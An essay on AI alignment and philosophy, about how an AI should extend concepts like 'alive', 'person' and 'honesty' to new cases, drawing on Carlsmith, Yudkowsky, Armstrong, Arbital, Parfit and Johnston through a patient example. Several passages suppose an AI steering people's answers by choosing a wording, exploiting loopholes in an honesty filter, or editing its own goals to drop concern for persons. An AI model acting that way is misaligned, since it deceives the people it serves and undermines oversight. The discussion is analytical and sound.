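Joe Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is the fullest recent statement of the view. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, but the essay gives only his own views. He compares philosophy to what machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training examples. People learn words such as "honest" and "harm" from a limited range of everyday cases. In less familiar cases, they become less sure how a word applies and have to reason about it.

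The reasoning goes back and forth between principles and judgments about cases. For example, a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone then describes a man who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people deny that he knows the time, so the philosopher amends the definition. Sometimes people revise the intuition instead. Someone who has always thought it fine to eat meat may decide that the principles they accept rule it out. The aim is a "reflective equilibrium", in which principles and judgments fit together as well as possible.

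Carlsmith doubts that this process always has one correct result. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even people who start from the same values might refine their concepts differently and reach different verdicts. They may still care which refinement prevails, because one of them is their own. Similarly, many endings might fit a novelist's unfinished book, but the novelist would still care which one a friend added.

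Carlsmith extends this doubt to the scientific image. In a footnote, he suggests that there may be no true answer about whether some of our concepts still apply after our scientific ontology shifts, and that whether they apply may depend partly on how disposed we are to keep using them. If so, an AI could get all the physics right, reason without error, and still drop the concept of a person where we would have kept it. This is why Carlsmith wants "human-like" philosophy, not just good philosophy. Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

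He separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it, and he worries less about the ability, since an AI that is better than people at everything will also be better at predicting what they would conclude. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is similarly optimistic, partly because philosophers don't need a laboratory and partly because an AI could presumably copy whatever lets humans make philosophical progress. But an AI could predict what Ana would say about a new kind of treatment without caring what she would say.

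The disposition is hard to train because later events can't show whether an answer, such as the verdict on pigs, was correct, as they can for a forecast. Carlsmith suggests training on excellent examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, using other AIs to help people judge reasoning they couldn't assess alone, and watching how AIs change when they reflect in a contained setting. These are sensible experiments, but they all rely at some point on people to judge the results.

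### How human-like the AI's concepts need to be

An AI trained on human examples might end up with a concept that only resembles ours. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. He argues that such an AI could still be safe. Image classifiers make mistakes about cats that no human would make, yet they classify most new pictures correctly. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice.

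Carlsmith's argument depends on how the AI uses the concept. Suppose that 1,000 statements about Ana's treatment pass the AI's test for honesty, but ten of them are misleading. If the AI chooses among the 1,000 on medical grounds unrelated to these errors, it misleads her about one time in a hundred. If it chooses the statement that scores highest on its own concept of honesty, and a misleading one happens to score highest, it misleads her every time. Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous in an AI that shaped the whole future to fit it. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and use concepts like honesty to rule actions out.

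An AI that filters its actions but has a strong reason to mislead Ana would be drawn to exactly those ten statements, because its filter lets them through. Carlsmith regards this "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem as one of the two biggest for his approach, along with giving the constraint enough weight without making the AI uselessly cautious. He adds that an AI's concept of lying might no longer apply if the AI came to think in terms as different from its old ones as quantum mechanics is from Newtonian mechanics. So an AI that only filters its actions can also have an ontological crisis, and would then need to extend the concept by reflection.

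The later essay limits this reassurance, because a small difference between the AI's version of a concept and ours can matter more the closer a case lies to the concept's boundary. Carlsmith proposes starting with AIs that avoid obvious wrongs, such as killing people or escaping human control, and using their help to build AIs that can handle subtler questions. He admits that manipulation may become a problem before those later AIs exist. The first AIs capable of helping will already be able to influence the people they help, and even among humans it is hard to say where advice ends and manipulation begins.

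### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

The idea of acting on what people would conclude, rather than on what they now say, is much older than these essays. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

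Yudkowsky described three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone will complain whether or not they get a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down. Yudkowsky also wanted all three to weaken the case for acting more quickly than they weaken the case for refraining. For example, if our remote descendants valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

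Yudkowsky described parts of the essay as "already obsolete" when he published it. He came to think he had confused a first question to put to humanity with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The proposal remained an ideal for the distant future. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nobody should attempt it with a first advanced AI, which should have a limited task instead. Even the phrase "know more" is complicated and value-laden, so the AI would need a good grasp of what people mean before it could begin. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humans probably shouldn't try the proposal at their present level of intelligence, even with a long time to deliberate.

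### Armstrong's model splintering

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong approached the problem through what he called model splintering, in which a coarse model gives way to a finer one and a single situation in the old model corresponds to many in the new. His slides *“Generalised” models* list the move from the ideal gas law to models of bouncing atoms and then to quantum models, the path that de Blanc's temperature agent followed. But he also applies the idea to moral categories. One of his examples is a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Those loyalties were compatible until Yugoslavia's breakup, a political change rather than a discovery in physics, forced the person to choose between them.

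Armstrong called the remedy concept extrapolation, the skill of carrying a concept safely from a narrow training situation to a more general one. *Concept extrapolation key posts* gives, as the extreme case, a definition of "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. Armstrong's idea is broader than Carlsmith's because it covers translation into physics as well as everyday judgment about new cases.

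Armstrong also suggested what an AI should do when its training fits two goals. An AI that has learned from videos of happy people might conclude that its designers want happy people, or that they want more such videos. The second goal fits the training data better, but Armstrong thought the AI would be safer if it pursued both. This works well when one action serves both goals, but the AI must first have thought of the right goal. That goal must also refer to people themselves, not only to data about them, which raises what researchers call the pointers problem.

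When Filan interviewed him for *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong had left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to pursue the idea at a company, Aligned AI. In the interview, it was still an open question whether a concept has only one proper extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that AI alignment requires the ability to extrapolate concepts. Alignment may well require it, but that doesn't show that anyone can build it into a machine.

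### What Anthropic means by "ethical"

One developer, Anthropic, already relies on an AI to continue the ordinary use of ethical words. Its constitution for Claude, which Carlsmith helped to write, describes the values and behaviour the company intends. Anthropic uses it mainly to create and grade training data. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains that when it uses words like "good", "wise" and "ethical", it generally means whatever they normally mean. It does not try to settle whether ethics is objective. It allows that ethical talk may depend on culture, lack definite answers or even be confused, and reasons that Claude can try to be good without resolving this, as people do.

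Relying on what a word normally means is a reasonable way to avoid a bad definition. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing know a great deal about how people use "honest", and replacing this knowledge with a rule would probably lose some of it. But ordinary use doesn't settle cases where there is no practice to follow. No doctor has ever had to decide whether a running computer program is a patient who is still alive. In such cases, the normal meaning is only a starting point, and Claude has to extend the word in its own way.

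Anthropic doesn't rely on this alone. Under the constitution, Claude should give cooperation with legitimate human oversight priority over its broader ethical judgment. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist if Anthropic decides to correct it or shut it down. So if Claude extended "ethical" in a direction that people rejected, they could still intervene, provided they noticed.

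### Would a copy count as keeping Ana alive?

Suppose Ana has told her AI to keep her alive, and she is now dying of a brain disease. A new machine can scan her brain in enough detail to run a copy of her mind on a computer, but the scan destroys the brain. Could the AI scan her and report that it had done as she asked?

The AI would start from cases that nobody disputes. Ana is alive when she is asleep, when she is under anaesthetic, and after a heart transplant. Two principles fit all of these cases. The first is that she is alive as long as her body keeps functioning as an organism. The second is that she is alive as long as her mental life continues or can resume. These principles lead to opposite answers about the scan, so the AI needs further cases.

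In one such case, surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that do the same job, while she chats to her sons. She never seems to die, although her mind ends up running entirely on hardware. This supports the second principle. In another case, a gentler scanner leaves her brain unharmed, so Ana lies in bed while a copy of her runs on hardware down the corridor. If the copy were enough to keep her alive, the AI could stop treating the woman in the bed, and almost nobody would accept that. The AI could repair the principle by saying that a copy counts only if nothing else continues Ana's life. But then her survival could depend on whether a technician had made a second copy.

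Knowing the purpose of an instruction sometimes settles how to extend it, as it did when Ana wanted her sons to hear her news at the same moment, but here it helps only partly. If she wants to live so that someone with her memories and affections can advise her sons, the copy may serve her well. But if she dreads the end of her own experience, knowing that doesn't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether the copy would continue her experience.

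One of Yudkowsky's tests for whether Fred really wanted box B is whether he would look back and wish he had chosen it. The copy might also look back and be delighted that the AI went ahead, even if Ana had refused the scan. But the copy's approval can't show that Ana got what she wanted unless the copy is Ana. Her answer before the scan is better evidence. If she would agree as soon as someone explained the procedure, the distance is short. If her answer would depend on which of the two thought experiments she heard first, the spread is large and the AI should not decide for her.

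So while Ana can answer, the AI should ask her, and it should count the copy as keeping her alive only if she sees it that way. If she chooses the scan, her consent justifies it without the AI having to redefine "alive". Until then, the AI can continue ordinary treatment. If she permits, it could also use the gentler scanner, which would follow Armstrong's policy of pursuing both readings at once.

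The difficult version is the one in which she is unconscious, has left no instructions, and will soon die. Say that treatment gives her a 30 per cent chance of recovery, while the destructive scan has a 90 per cent chance of producing a working copy. Let c be how far a copy counts as keeping Ana alive, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Judged by that aim alone, the scan is the better choice if

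0.9 × c > 0.3

which means that c is more than one third. An AI could estimate the 0.9 and the 0.3 from medical data. If Carlsmith is right that such questions may have no true answer, no data will reveal c, because it reflects how people would choose to extend the word "alive".

Carlsmith observes that less is often at stake in more marginal cases. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer program, it may not matter much whether the pattern is alive, because it lacks most of what you value in living things. That is a good reason not to agonise over every boundary, but the stakes are high for Ana even if the copy is a marginal case of her survival, because her brain would be destroyed. Yudkowsky's preference for refraining over acting favours treatment, and I expect most doctors would agree, but it is a rule for acting under doubt and leaves c undecided.

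### If reflection leads to different places

Two careful people could disagree about Ana indefinitely, even though each has reached a reflective equilibrium and neither has made an obvious mistake. One starts with the gradual replacement of her neurons, concludes that a copy would be Ana, and dismisses any reluctance to abandon the woman in the bed as sentiment. The other starts with the woman in the bed, concludes that a copy is someone else, and decides that Ana died during the gradual replacement, though too slowly for anyone to notice.

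According to Arbital, an AI that extrapolates people's wishes should act where those wishes agree and otherwise leave things alone. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people don't need a worldwide agreement on pizza toppings. This approach works less well when doing nothing also favors one side, as it does if Ana will die within the hour.

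Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow as a version of the familiar question of whom it should be aligned to. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai argues that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that many of their methods must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of human traditions in their AIs, or find some compromise, and Wei Dai finds none of these acceptable. Ana's case shows that the problem is smaller when a decision mainly concerns one person who can still speak, because the AI can follow that person's way of extending the concept.

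The method of reflection matters as well as the starting point. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each acceptable by its own standards. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned against defining human-like philosophy to include reflective equilibrium, since some philosophers, including Peter Singer, reject it. Such a critic might give much less weight to intuitions about particular cases, and so might not object to leaving the woman in the bed.

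A later version of coherent extrapolated volition shows how much can depend on a technical choice. It used a parliament, an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which delegates for different people bargain over what the AI should do. If they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed what happens if 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. In Yudkowsky's illustration, such a dictator would create a hell 100 times as bad as an ordinary dictator's heaven is good. With heaven worth 1 to an ordinary person, the lottery is worth

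0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A future worth nothing is better than one in which the 1 per cent do harm, so the 1 per cent could demand every resource in exchange for not doing harm, and the rest would have reason to accept. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* points out that this flaw went unnoticed for many years. Designers could repair it by choosing a different fallback, but only after noticing it. According to Arbital, a project that kept trying new definitions until one gave acceptable answers would probably settle on the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

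### If the AI steers the reflection

As Carlsmith himself points out, an AI that consults people can also influence what they say. It might be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it words the question. Ana's sons might set c at 0.6 if the AI told them that their mother could wake up inside a computer, and at 0.2 if it told them that the machine would destroy her brain and start a program that resembled her. Both descriptions are defensible, but the two values fall on opposite sides of one third, so the AI would decide the matter by choosing which description to give the family.

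The AI can't avoid this problem by predicting what people will think in the future instead of asking them now. As Arbital notes, the AI's own actions will affect future opinion, and people left to themselves might damage their own minds. A prediction of what Ana would think after a year of talking with the AI is partly a prediction of what the AI would say to her.

A partial safeguard is to ask the question in several wordings, some chosen by people other than the AI, and to treat an answer that changes with the wording as no answer. The AI would then take the sons' 0.6 and 0.2 to mean that they had not made up their minds, and would go on treating their mother. This is Yudkowsky's test for spread, applied to actual people. It would catch crude steering, but an AI much better than humans at persuasion might find arguments that moved people the same way under every wording. Wei Dai doubts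 that human evaluations are safe against optimisation that strong.

The safeguard also works only if people can understand the question. Carlsmith expects some decisions to be too complicated or too urgent to explain. In those cases, the AI would have to extend the concept of manipulation without asking anyone. People could still examine how it had handled simpler cases, but they would have to trust that it reasoned the same way about the ones they couldn't follow.

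## Whether value carries over when a valued thing turns out to be made of parts

Suppose Ana's AI has translated her into its new physics without error. It knows which arrangement of particles she is, and which changes in it amount to pain, recovery or death. The AI could still ask why it should care about an arrangement of particles as it used to care about Ana. No measurement can answer that, because the question is about value. Advocates of anchoring and translation assume that the concern carries over, while some advocates of revision doubt it.

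### The rescue principle

Arbital's principle of rescuing the utility function supports the assumption. Under this principle, if X, which we value, turns out to consist of Y, then Y inherits the value of X by default. The name echoes an old rule that scientific theories must save the phenomena, meaning they must reproduce what people already observe. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the planets still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning.

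In Arbital's warmth example, a species values warmth in the world itself, much as people want their friends to be happy and not just to seem so. When scientists first suggest that heat is moving particles, one member of the species imagines particles speeding up, feels no warmth at the thought, and rejects the theory. Once scientists prove it, she could decide that her sense of warmth was an illusion and nothing is really warm, or that things like a hot bath were warm all along.

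According to Arbital, concluding that heat is worthless because it is made of moving particles confuses two claims. Physics supports the claim that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but not the claim that only basic heat could be worth having, which is a judgment about value. Nor does heat lose its value because the thought of particles brings no warm feeling. Emotions attach to the picture of the world that a creature is born with, and nobody had reason to expect that picture to match fundamental physics. Arbital therefore advises the species to imagine warmth whenever it imagines fast-moving particles, and denies that this is self-deception.

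This diagnosis seems right, and it applies to Ana. We may discover that she is made of particles, but saying she is "only particles" adds a value judgment that the discovery doesn't support.

The principle is easier to accept for heat than for pain. Anyone can follow how fast-moving molecules break the bonds in an ice cube and pass their motion to their neighbours, so it is clear that motion does everything heat was supposed to do. Nobody can yet follow how brain activity amounts to pain. Arbital admits that the principle may feel like a blind instruction when the link is too complicated to picture, but holds that the argument for it is the same.

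One reader of the article objected that heat as we feel it is basic, and that moving particles are just a model of it. This is close to Sellars's worry about the pink ice cube, and it is more serious for pain, which matters because of how it feels. But the objection gives an AI no reason to stop caring about pain, because if felt pain is basic, it still exists and the AI can still relieve it.

### When one valued thing proves to be two

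Suppose the species had also counted the heat of chili peppers as warmth. A chili straight from the fridge still tastes hot, because a chemical in it sets off nerve endings that also respond to high temperatures. Fires and chilies produce similar sensations for different reasons, so "Y inherits the value of X" no longer picks out a single Y.

In the Arbital article, the species might keep valuing both kinds of heat while recognising that they are different. Or the discovery might change how its members feel, and they might decide that chilies never had what they loved about fires. The article calls this a more complicated rescue and doesn't give a rule for choosing between the two outcomes.

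A species that went on valuing both kinds of warmth might accept a freezing winter in exchange for a good chili harvest. That would be a terrible trade if its members had wanted warmth partly so that their old people would survive the winter. Their purpose would settle the question, as Ana's did when she wanted her sons to hear her news at the same moment. But if they valued warmth purely for its own sake, they would have no such purpose to decide by.

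### Three kinds of agent

Arbital describes three agents that might discover that heat is the motion of particles. The first is confused. It still has its old feelings about warmth, knows they don't fit the new physics, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth, as though it had never had any. The third values the motion of particles the way it used to value warmth.

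Neither the agent that dropped the value nor the agent that kept it wants to change. Since we can't choose between them on grounds of coherence, Arbital appeals to the intuitions of people who are still confused, and asks whether it is sensible to end up valuing nothing.

This is somewhat circular, because the word "should" may itself need rescuing. People who expected rightness to be a basic property of the universe may be as disappointed as those who expected warmth to be one. Arbital accepts this and replies that the principle at least supports its own use once someone has adopted it. That is true, but giving up on "should" might be equally stable.

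Arbital also suggests asking what you would have valued if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it. A child who grew up knowing that heat is motion would probably enjoy a warm bath as much as anyone. This question is useful for separating the shock of a discovery from its content. It is weaker as an argument, because children also grow up taking for granted many things they should question.

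An appeal to intuition can still be good advice for humans, since they are the ones who are confused. Arbital suggests it is perhaps lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds. Someone half persuaded that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and may come to reject the idea. An AI that could edit its own goal would lack this protection. If it removed Ana from the goal, or kept a distorted version of her welfare, it would have no motive to correct the change. Designers therefore have good reason to decide in advance how the AI should respond to the discovery.

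### Values that rest on a mistake

The rescue principle doesn't protect every belief about value. Suppose the species had accepted the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and believed that caloric made warm things good. After scientists disproved the theory, members of the species could value the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, or stop valuing warmth. Or they could, in Arbital's term, "rewind" to the feelings they had before the theory misled them, and attach those feelings to what heat really is. Arbital presents rewinding as the most appealing option, and the same answer would apply to someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted and then stopped believing in God.

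It is less clear what to do with a moral theory that didn't start from a factual mistake. In an example on Arbital, Alice believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could go back to her feelings about ownership and effort and rebuild the theory from there. But she could just as well keep the whole theory and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms.

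Rewinding is also risky. As Arbital points out, the belief that God created all souls equal helped turn people against slavery. An AI that discarded every value with a factual mistake in its history might discard equal rights along with the theology. Arbital leaves open which of these values an AI should keep.

An AI with the goal of protecting persons therefore needs to know whether concern for persons can survive learning what they are made of, as the love of warmth survived the discovery that heat is molecular motion, or must be abandoned, as the theory of caloric was. If people care about persons only because they take them to have souls, redescribing persons in scientific terms may not be enough to preserve that concern. Derek Parfit and Mark Johnston disagreed about a very similar question.

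### Parfit's argument from below

Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He held that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events, with no soul in addition. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), he still treats persons as real. A statue just consists in a lump of bronze, but it isn't the same thing as the lump, since melting the statue destroys it and leaves the bronze. Persons exist in a similar way, distinct from their bodies and experiences but not separate from them.

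His argument is short:

1. Personal identity, the fact that someone in the future will be me, just consists in certain other facts.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. So personal identity doesn't matter. What matters can only be one or more of the facts in which it consists.

Parfit thinks most of what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that normally link the stages of a life.

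Suppose brain damage leaves Ana permanently unconscious while her heart and lungs keep working. She is still alive, but on Parfit's view her being alive just consists in facts like the working of her organs. If their working does nobody any good, neither does her being alive, and the AI should respect an earlier request to let her heart stop. An opponent could reply that Ana's heartbeat is good because it keeps her alive, and being alive is good. Parfit thinks the opponent is treating the word "alive" as more important than anything that is happening to her.

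In another of his examples, every cell in Ana's brain has a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them all with healthy replicas. They could replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or they could remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones. Either way, the resulting person has the same new cells in the same places. But if a person survives only as long as her brain does, the hundred operations save Ana, while removing all the old cells first kills her and creates a replica.

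If the hundred operations carried a 10 per cent risk that nobody wakes up, and the other procedure a 1 per cent risk, an AI that had to preserve Ana's identity, understood in this way, would still choose the hundred operations. Parfit's argument supports choosing the other procedure, because he doesn't believe the order of removing and inserting can matter in itself.

### Johnston's argument from above

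Johnston named this "the argument from below" and attacked it in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves*, a chapter Parfit answered before it was published. A superlative self would be a soul or something similarly special. According to Parfit, Johnston objects that the argument proves far too much. If everything just consists in facts about particles, and those facts don't matter in themselves, then nothing matters. Johnston considers this conclusion absurd and rejects the second premise.

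Johnston prefers to argue from above, holding that facts that don't matter in themselves can matter because of what they constitute. According to *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?*, which defends reductionism against him, his view allows a painting to have value in its own right while the paint and canvas are valuable only because they make up the painting. This is very close to the rescue principle, under which the parts also take their value from the whole.

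Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, gives an example in which most people would argue from above. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker because they have a fatty coating. Nobody would think the coating important in itself, but if this fictional neuroscience were true, people would conclude that the coating mattered after all.

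Kowalczyk claims only that someone who argues from below needs an independent reason to think that the lower-level facts don't matter, not that arguments from above always win. I think the two medical cases suggest that value carries over if the reason for valuing the original thing still applies to what it turned out to be. Pain is still bad once we know which fibres carry it, so the fibres matter. But when Ana can never be conscious again, most of what made her being alive good has gone, even if we still call her alive. The rescue principle is therefore a sensible default, but it has exceptions.

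Johnston's broader position is minimalism, the view that ordinary practices and concerns don't depend on metaphysical theories. People can keep promises without first establishing that they have souls. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992), Johnston writes of "the manifest world of our common lived experience", where many boundaries follow our practical concerns rather than the structure of fundamental reality. He argues that if those concerns survive criticism, the boundaries are as deep "as anything ever gets". On this view, concern for persons doesn't rest on a theory that would have to be undone, just as the love of warmth never rested on the caloric theory of heat.

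Parfit has some evidence on the other side. Many people who say they don't believe in souls still insist that any future person must either be them or not be them, even if surgeons have replaced half of that person's cells. This makes sense only if identity depends on something all-or-nothing, such as a soul, so Parfit suspects that their beliefs are inconsistent. Even if he is right, their concern for particular people may still be justified. Someone could have a confused theory of what makes Ana the same person and still have excellent reasons to look after her.

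### Where the argument stops

Parfit answers the charge of nihilism by restricting his argument. Suppose you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells you that there is a copse there. You have learned only that people can call those trees a copse. Parfit thinks personal identity is similar. Someone who understood the concept of a person and knew all the facts about Ana's physical and psychological continuity could work out whether she had survived. But understanding the concepts and knowing how her particles moved would not be enough to work out all the relevant facts about her. The argument therefore applies to the step from identity to continuity but doesn't extend to particles.

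Johnston later also denied that the step from identity to continuity is conceptual. According to *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?*, he pointed out that nobody can establish reductionism just by thinking about concepts. Parfit himself had accepted that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against it. Parfit could perhaps reply that evidence is needed to rule out souls, and that the remaining link is then conceptual, but the paper concludes that this reply fails. Kowalczyk objects that the facts about continuity seem compatible with there being no persons at all, and since words can't bring persons into existence, the link can't be merely verbal.

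The paper's own solution is a more radical reductionism, based on the philosopher Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist thought. On this view, nothing with parts is ultimately real, and persons are useful fictions. A statement about persons can still be conventionally true, meaning that it uses such fictions and reliably leads to successful practice. An AI could keep "protect persons" as a goal of this kind. But success has to be judged by somebody's interests. If the AI used its own interests, it might drop the fiction of persons as soon as that fiction stopped being useful to it.

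Parfit's restriction matters more to an AI's designers than the rest of the dispute. Neither he nor Johnston thinks that Ana's suffering matters less because she is made of particles. Parfit even says that whether an unfamiliar creature was unconscious or in great pain could not be a merely verbal question. An AI that cited his work as a reason to care about nothing would have misunderstood it.

### One person divided into two

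Parfit's other argument doesn't rely on the disputed premise. People have lost the use of half their brain and survived with little psychological change. Suppose that either half of Ana's brain could support her whole mental life, and that her body is dying. If surgeons destroyed one half and transplanted the other into a healthy body like hers, it would be unreasonable to deny that she had survived. Suppose instead that they transplant each half into a different healthy body like hers. Two people wake up, each with her memories and character.

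Parfit argues that they can't both be Ana, because they are two different people. Nor can just one of them be Ana, since each has the same relation to her. So it seems that neither can be called Ana. But her relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other half had been destroyed, and that relation would have contained everything that matters in survival. The other half's survival can't take any of that away. Parfit concludes that what matters is something other than identity.

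He compares this to a community in which children are always born as twins and suffer badly if they lose their only sibling. Everyone there believes it is vital to have a twin. When some parents have triplets, their children have no twin in the strict sense, but nobody should be alarmed, because what mattered was having at least one sibling.

Brueckner, one of Parfit's critics, noticed that Parfit's argument might be circular. Parfit seemed to assume that identity matters in order to show that division leaves identity indeterminate, and then to use that indeterminacy to show that identity doesn't matter. Parfit (1993) discusses Brueckner's suggestion for avoiding this, which is to present the argument as a reductio that assumes identity matters and derives something unacceptable. The version with one and two transplants relies mainly on comparing the two cases.

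Johnston originally held that when a person divides in two, it is indeterminate who is who, and that such cases don't bear on what matters in the actual world, where nobody divides. Brian Garrett disputes this view in his discussion paper *Johnston on fission* (2004). According to Kowalczyk, Johnston now thinks the original person survives as both resulting people, much as the tiger species survives in both Bengal and Sumatra.

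### What division does to "protect persons"

An AI told to protect Ana would have to choose among these views. The table shows whether it would regard her as protected.

| What the AI takes protection to require | One half transplanted | Both halves transplanted |
|---|---|---|
| A single future person who is Ana | Yes | No |
| At least one person with enough of her brain who is psychologically continuous with her | Yes | Yes |
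| Ana's survival, possibly in two bodies at once | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's survival, which division leaves indeterminate | Yes | No definite answer |

The difference could cost a life. Suppose each transplant has an independent 0.8 chance of success, and that surgeons can't keep one half in reserve. If they transplant both, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The chance that at least one transplant succeeds is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. But an AI that requires a single future person who is Ana doesn't count the case where both succeed as survival, so it gives her a 0.32 chance if the surgeons transplant both halves and a 0.8 chance if they transplant one. It would therefore tell them to transplant one half and discard the other, which would raise the chance that nobody wakes up from 4 per cent to 20 per cent.

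Almost nobody would want that, which is a strong reason not to define the goal in terms of strict identity, but not a reason to replace the concept of a person with continuity in every case. Johnston's claim about the actual world suggests a more modest approach, in which the AI keeps the ordinary concept for ordinary patients and uses a separate rule for cases of division. People can agree on that rule even if they disagree about who wakes up.

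The goal of maximizing the number of protected persons would create the opposite problem. Dividing a healthy Ana would produce two people to protect, so an AI with that goal would have a reason to divide her. Parfit says that division loses nothing that matters in survival, but Ana might still object to sharing her sons with somebody else, and the AI would need her consent.

Valuing continuity instead of persons would also affect ordinary decisions. Kowalczyk considers the principle that a later benefit compensates someone for an earlier burden only to the extent that the two stages of life are psychologically connected. In Kowalczyk's example, a man works hard in his twenties to save for a holiday. He can take one month off at 35 or, because of compound interest, two months at 45, but around his fortieth birthday he has episodes of amnesia and his character changes. If the connection to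 his younger self has a strength of 0.8 at 35 and 0.3 at 45 (invented figures), the shorter holiday counts as 0.8 months and the longer one as 0.6. An AI that followed this principle would advise him to take the shorter holiday. Some people might accept that advice, but it reflects a change in values that designers should not make by accident while updating the AI's vocabulary.

Parfit's conclusion is also mainly about the special concern people have for their own future. *Self Matters* defends this concern, arguing that if something will happen to me, that is itself a reason for me to care about it in a special way. An AI can protect Ana without settling this question, because it has never had this kind of concern for her. It can relieve her pain today whether or not she will be the same person in ten years.

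### Johnston's later doubts

Johnston's more recent work raises a problem for his own minimalism. According to worm theory, people extend through time much as they extend through space, with different parts at different times. If Ana is a long "worm" like this, then the part of her from birth to next Tuesday is a shorter worm that thinks and feels just as she does until then. Johnston calls these shorter worms personites. He argues that if persons have moral status, so do personites, and that this would wreck ordinary morality.

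Suppose Ana's AI recommends a month of painful exercises that will make that month worse by 5 and each of the next twelve months better by 2. Ana's total is −5 + 24 = 19, so the exercises are well worth doing. But a personite that ends with the month of exercises gets −5, and those that end one and two months later get −3 and −1. An AI that had adopted worm theory, and had been told never to sacrifice one person for another, might conclude that it should not recommend the exercises. In Johnston's own example, even learning Hungarian for a trip to Budapest is unfair to the personites that study but end before the trip.

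Kowalczyk replies with an argument that Johnston once used against Parfit. Johnston now says that it can't matter in itself whether a worm is a complete life or only part of one. But if only complete lives are persons, we can argue from above that it does matter. A similar puzzle arises for cats, since a cat minus its tail looks very like a cat, yet nobody concludes that every cat contains a crowd of cats. These replies seem good enough to justify keeping Ana in treatment. Johnston draws a different lesson. According to *Mark Johnston*, a profile on his website, he now thinks that each of us is an embodied will that endures through time, and that reductionists such as Parfit overlook this will.

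Kowalczyk is more troubled by the question of why persons should be morally special at all. Even if people had souls, we could still ask why it matters that a benefit goes to the same soul that bore the burden. Kowalczyk takes a possible answer from Johnston, that persons deserve respect because they are reflective beings who feel called on to live their lives and shape them by their own idea of the good. Ana feels called on to live her whole life, not the part that ends next Tuesday, and this would explain why the AI should weigh the exercises over her whole life. But an AI could use this explanation only if its model still represented her as someone with a life to lead.

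## Whether the concepts of agency, manipulation and welfare are sound enough to build on

An AI that represents Ana as someone with a life to lead must have some idea of the difference between Ana leading her life and someone else leading it for her. Anchoring relies on the everyday version of that idea. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the everyday version is deeply confused and that nobody has found a good replacement.

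Suppose Ana intends to stay in her own house. Her AI adviser tells her, truthfully, that her younger son drives past every night to check that her lights are on. Within a week, she wants to move in with him. The AI had estimated a 90 per cent chance that she would want to move if it mentioned her son's drives, a 10 per cent chance if it instead mentioned that two of her friends had regretted such a move, and a 20 per cent chance if it mentioned neither. Did it advise her or manipulate her?

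### A will with no causes behind it

Byrnes traces the everyday idea of agency to the feeling of surprise. People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they call a birthday exciting. In the same way, he argues, they take an animal or a person to be unpredictable by nature, and not just hard for them to predict. They speak of "wanting" when they can't foresee the movements but can foresee the result. Nobody can say exactly how a man's hand will travel to his coffee cup, but they can be fairly sure he will drink the coffee. People also believe that something inside them does their own wanting, and Byrnes calls this the Active Self. They think its wants cause actions and are themselves uncaused.

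This is why a causal explanation of a desire can feel like a threat to freedom. Someone who learns that ghrelin, a hormone the empty stomach releases, made them want lunch may feel a little like a puppet.

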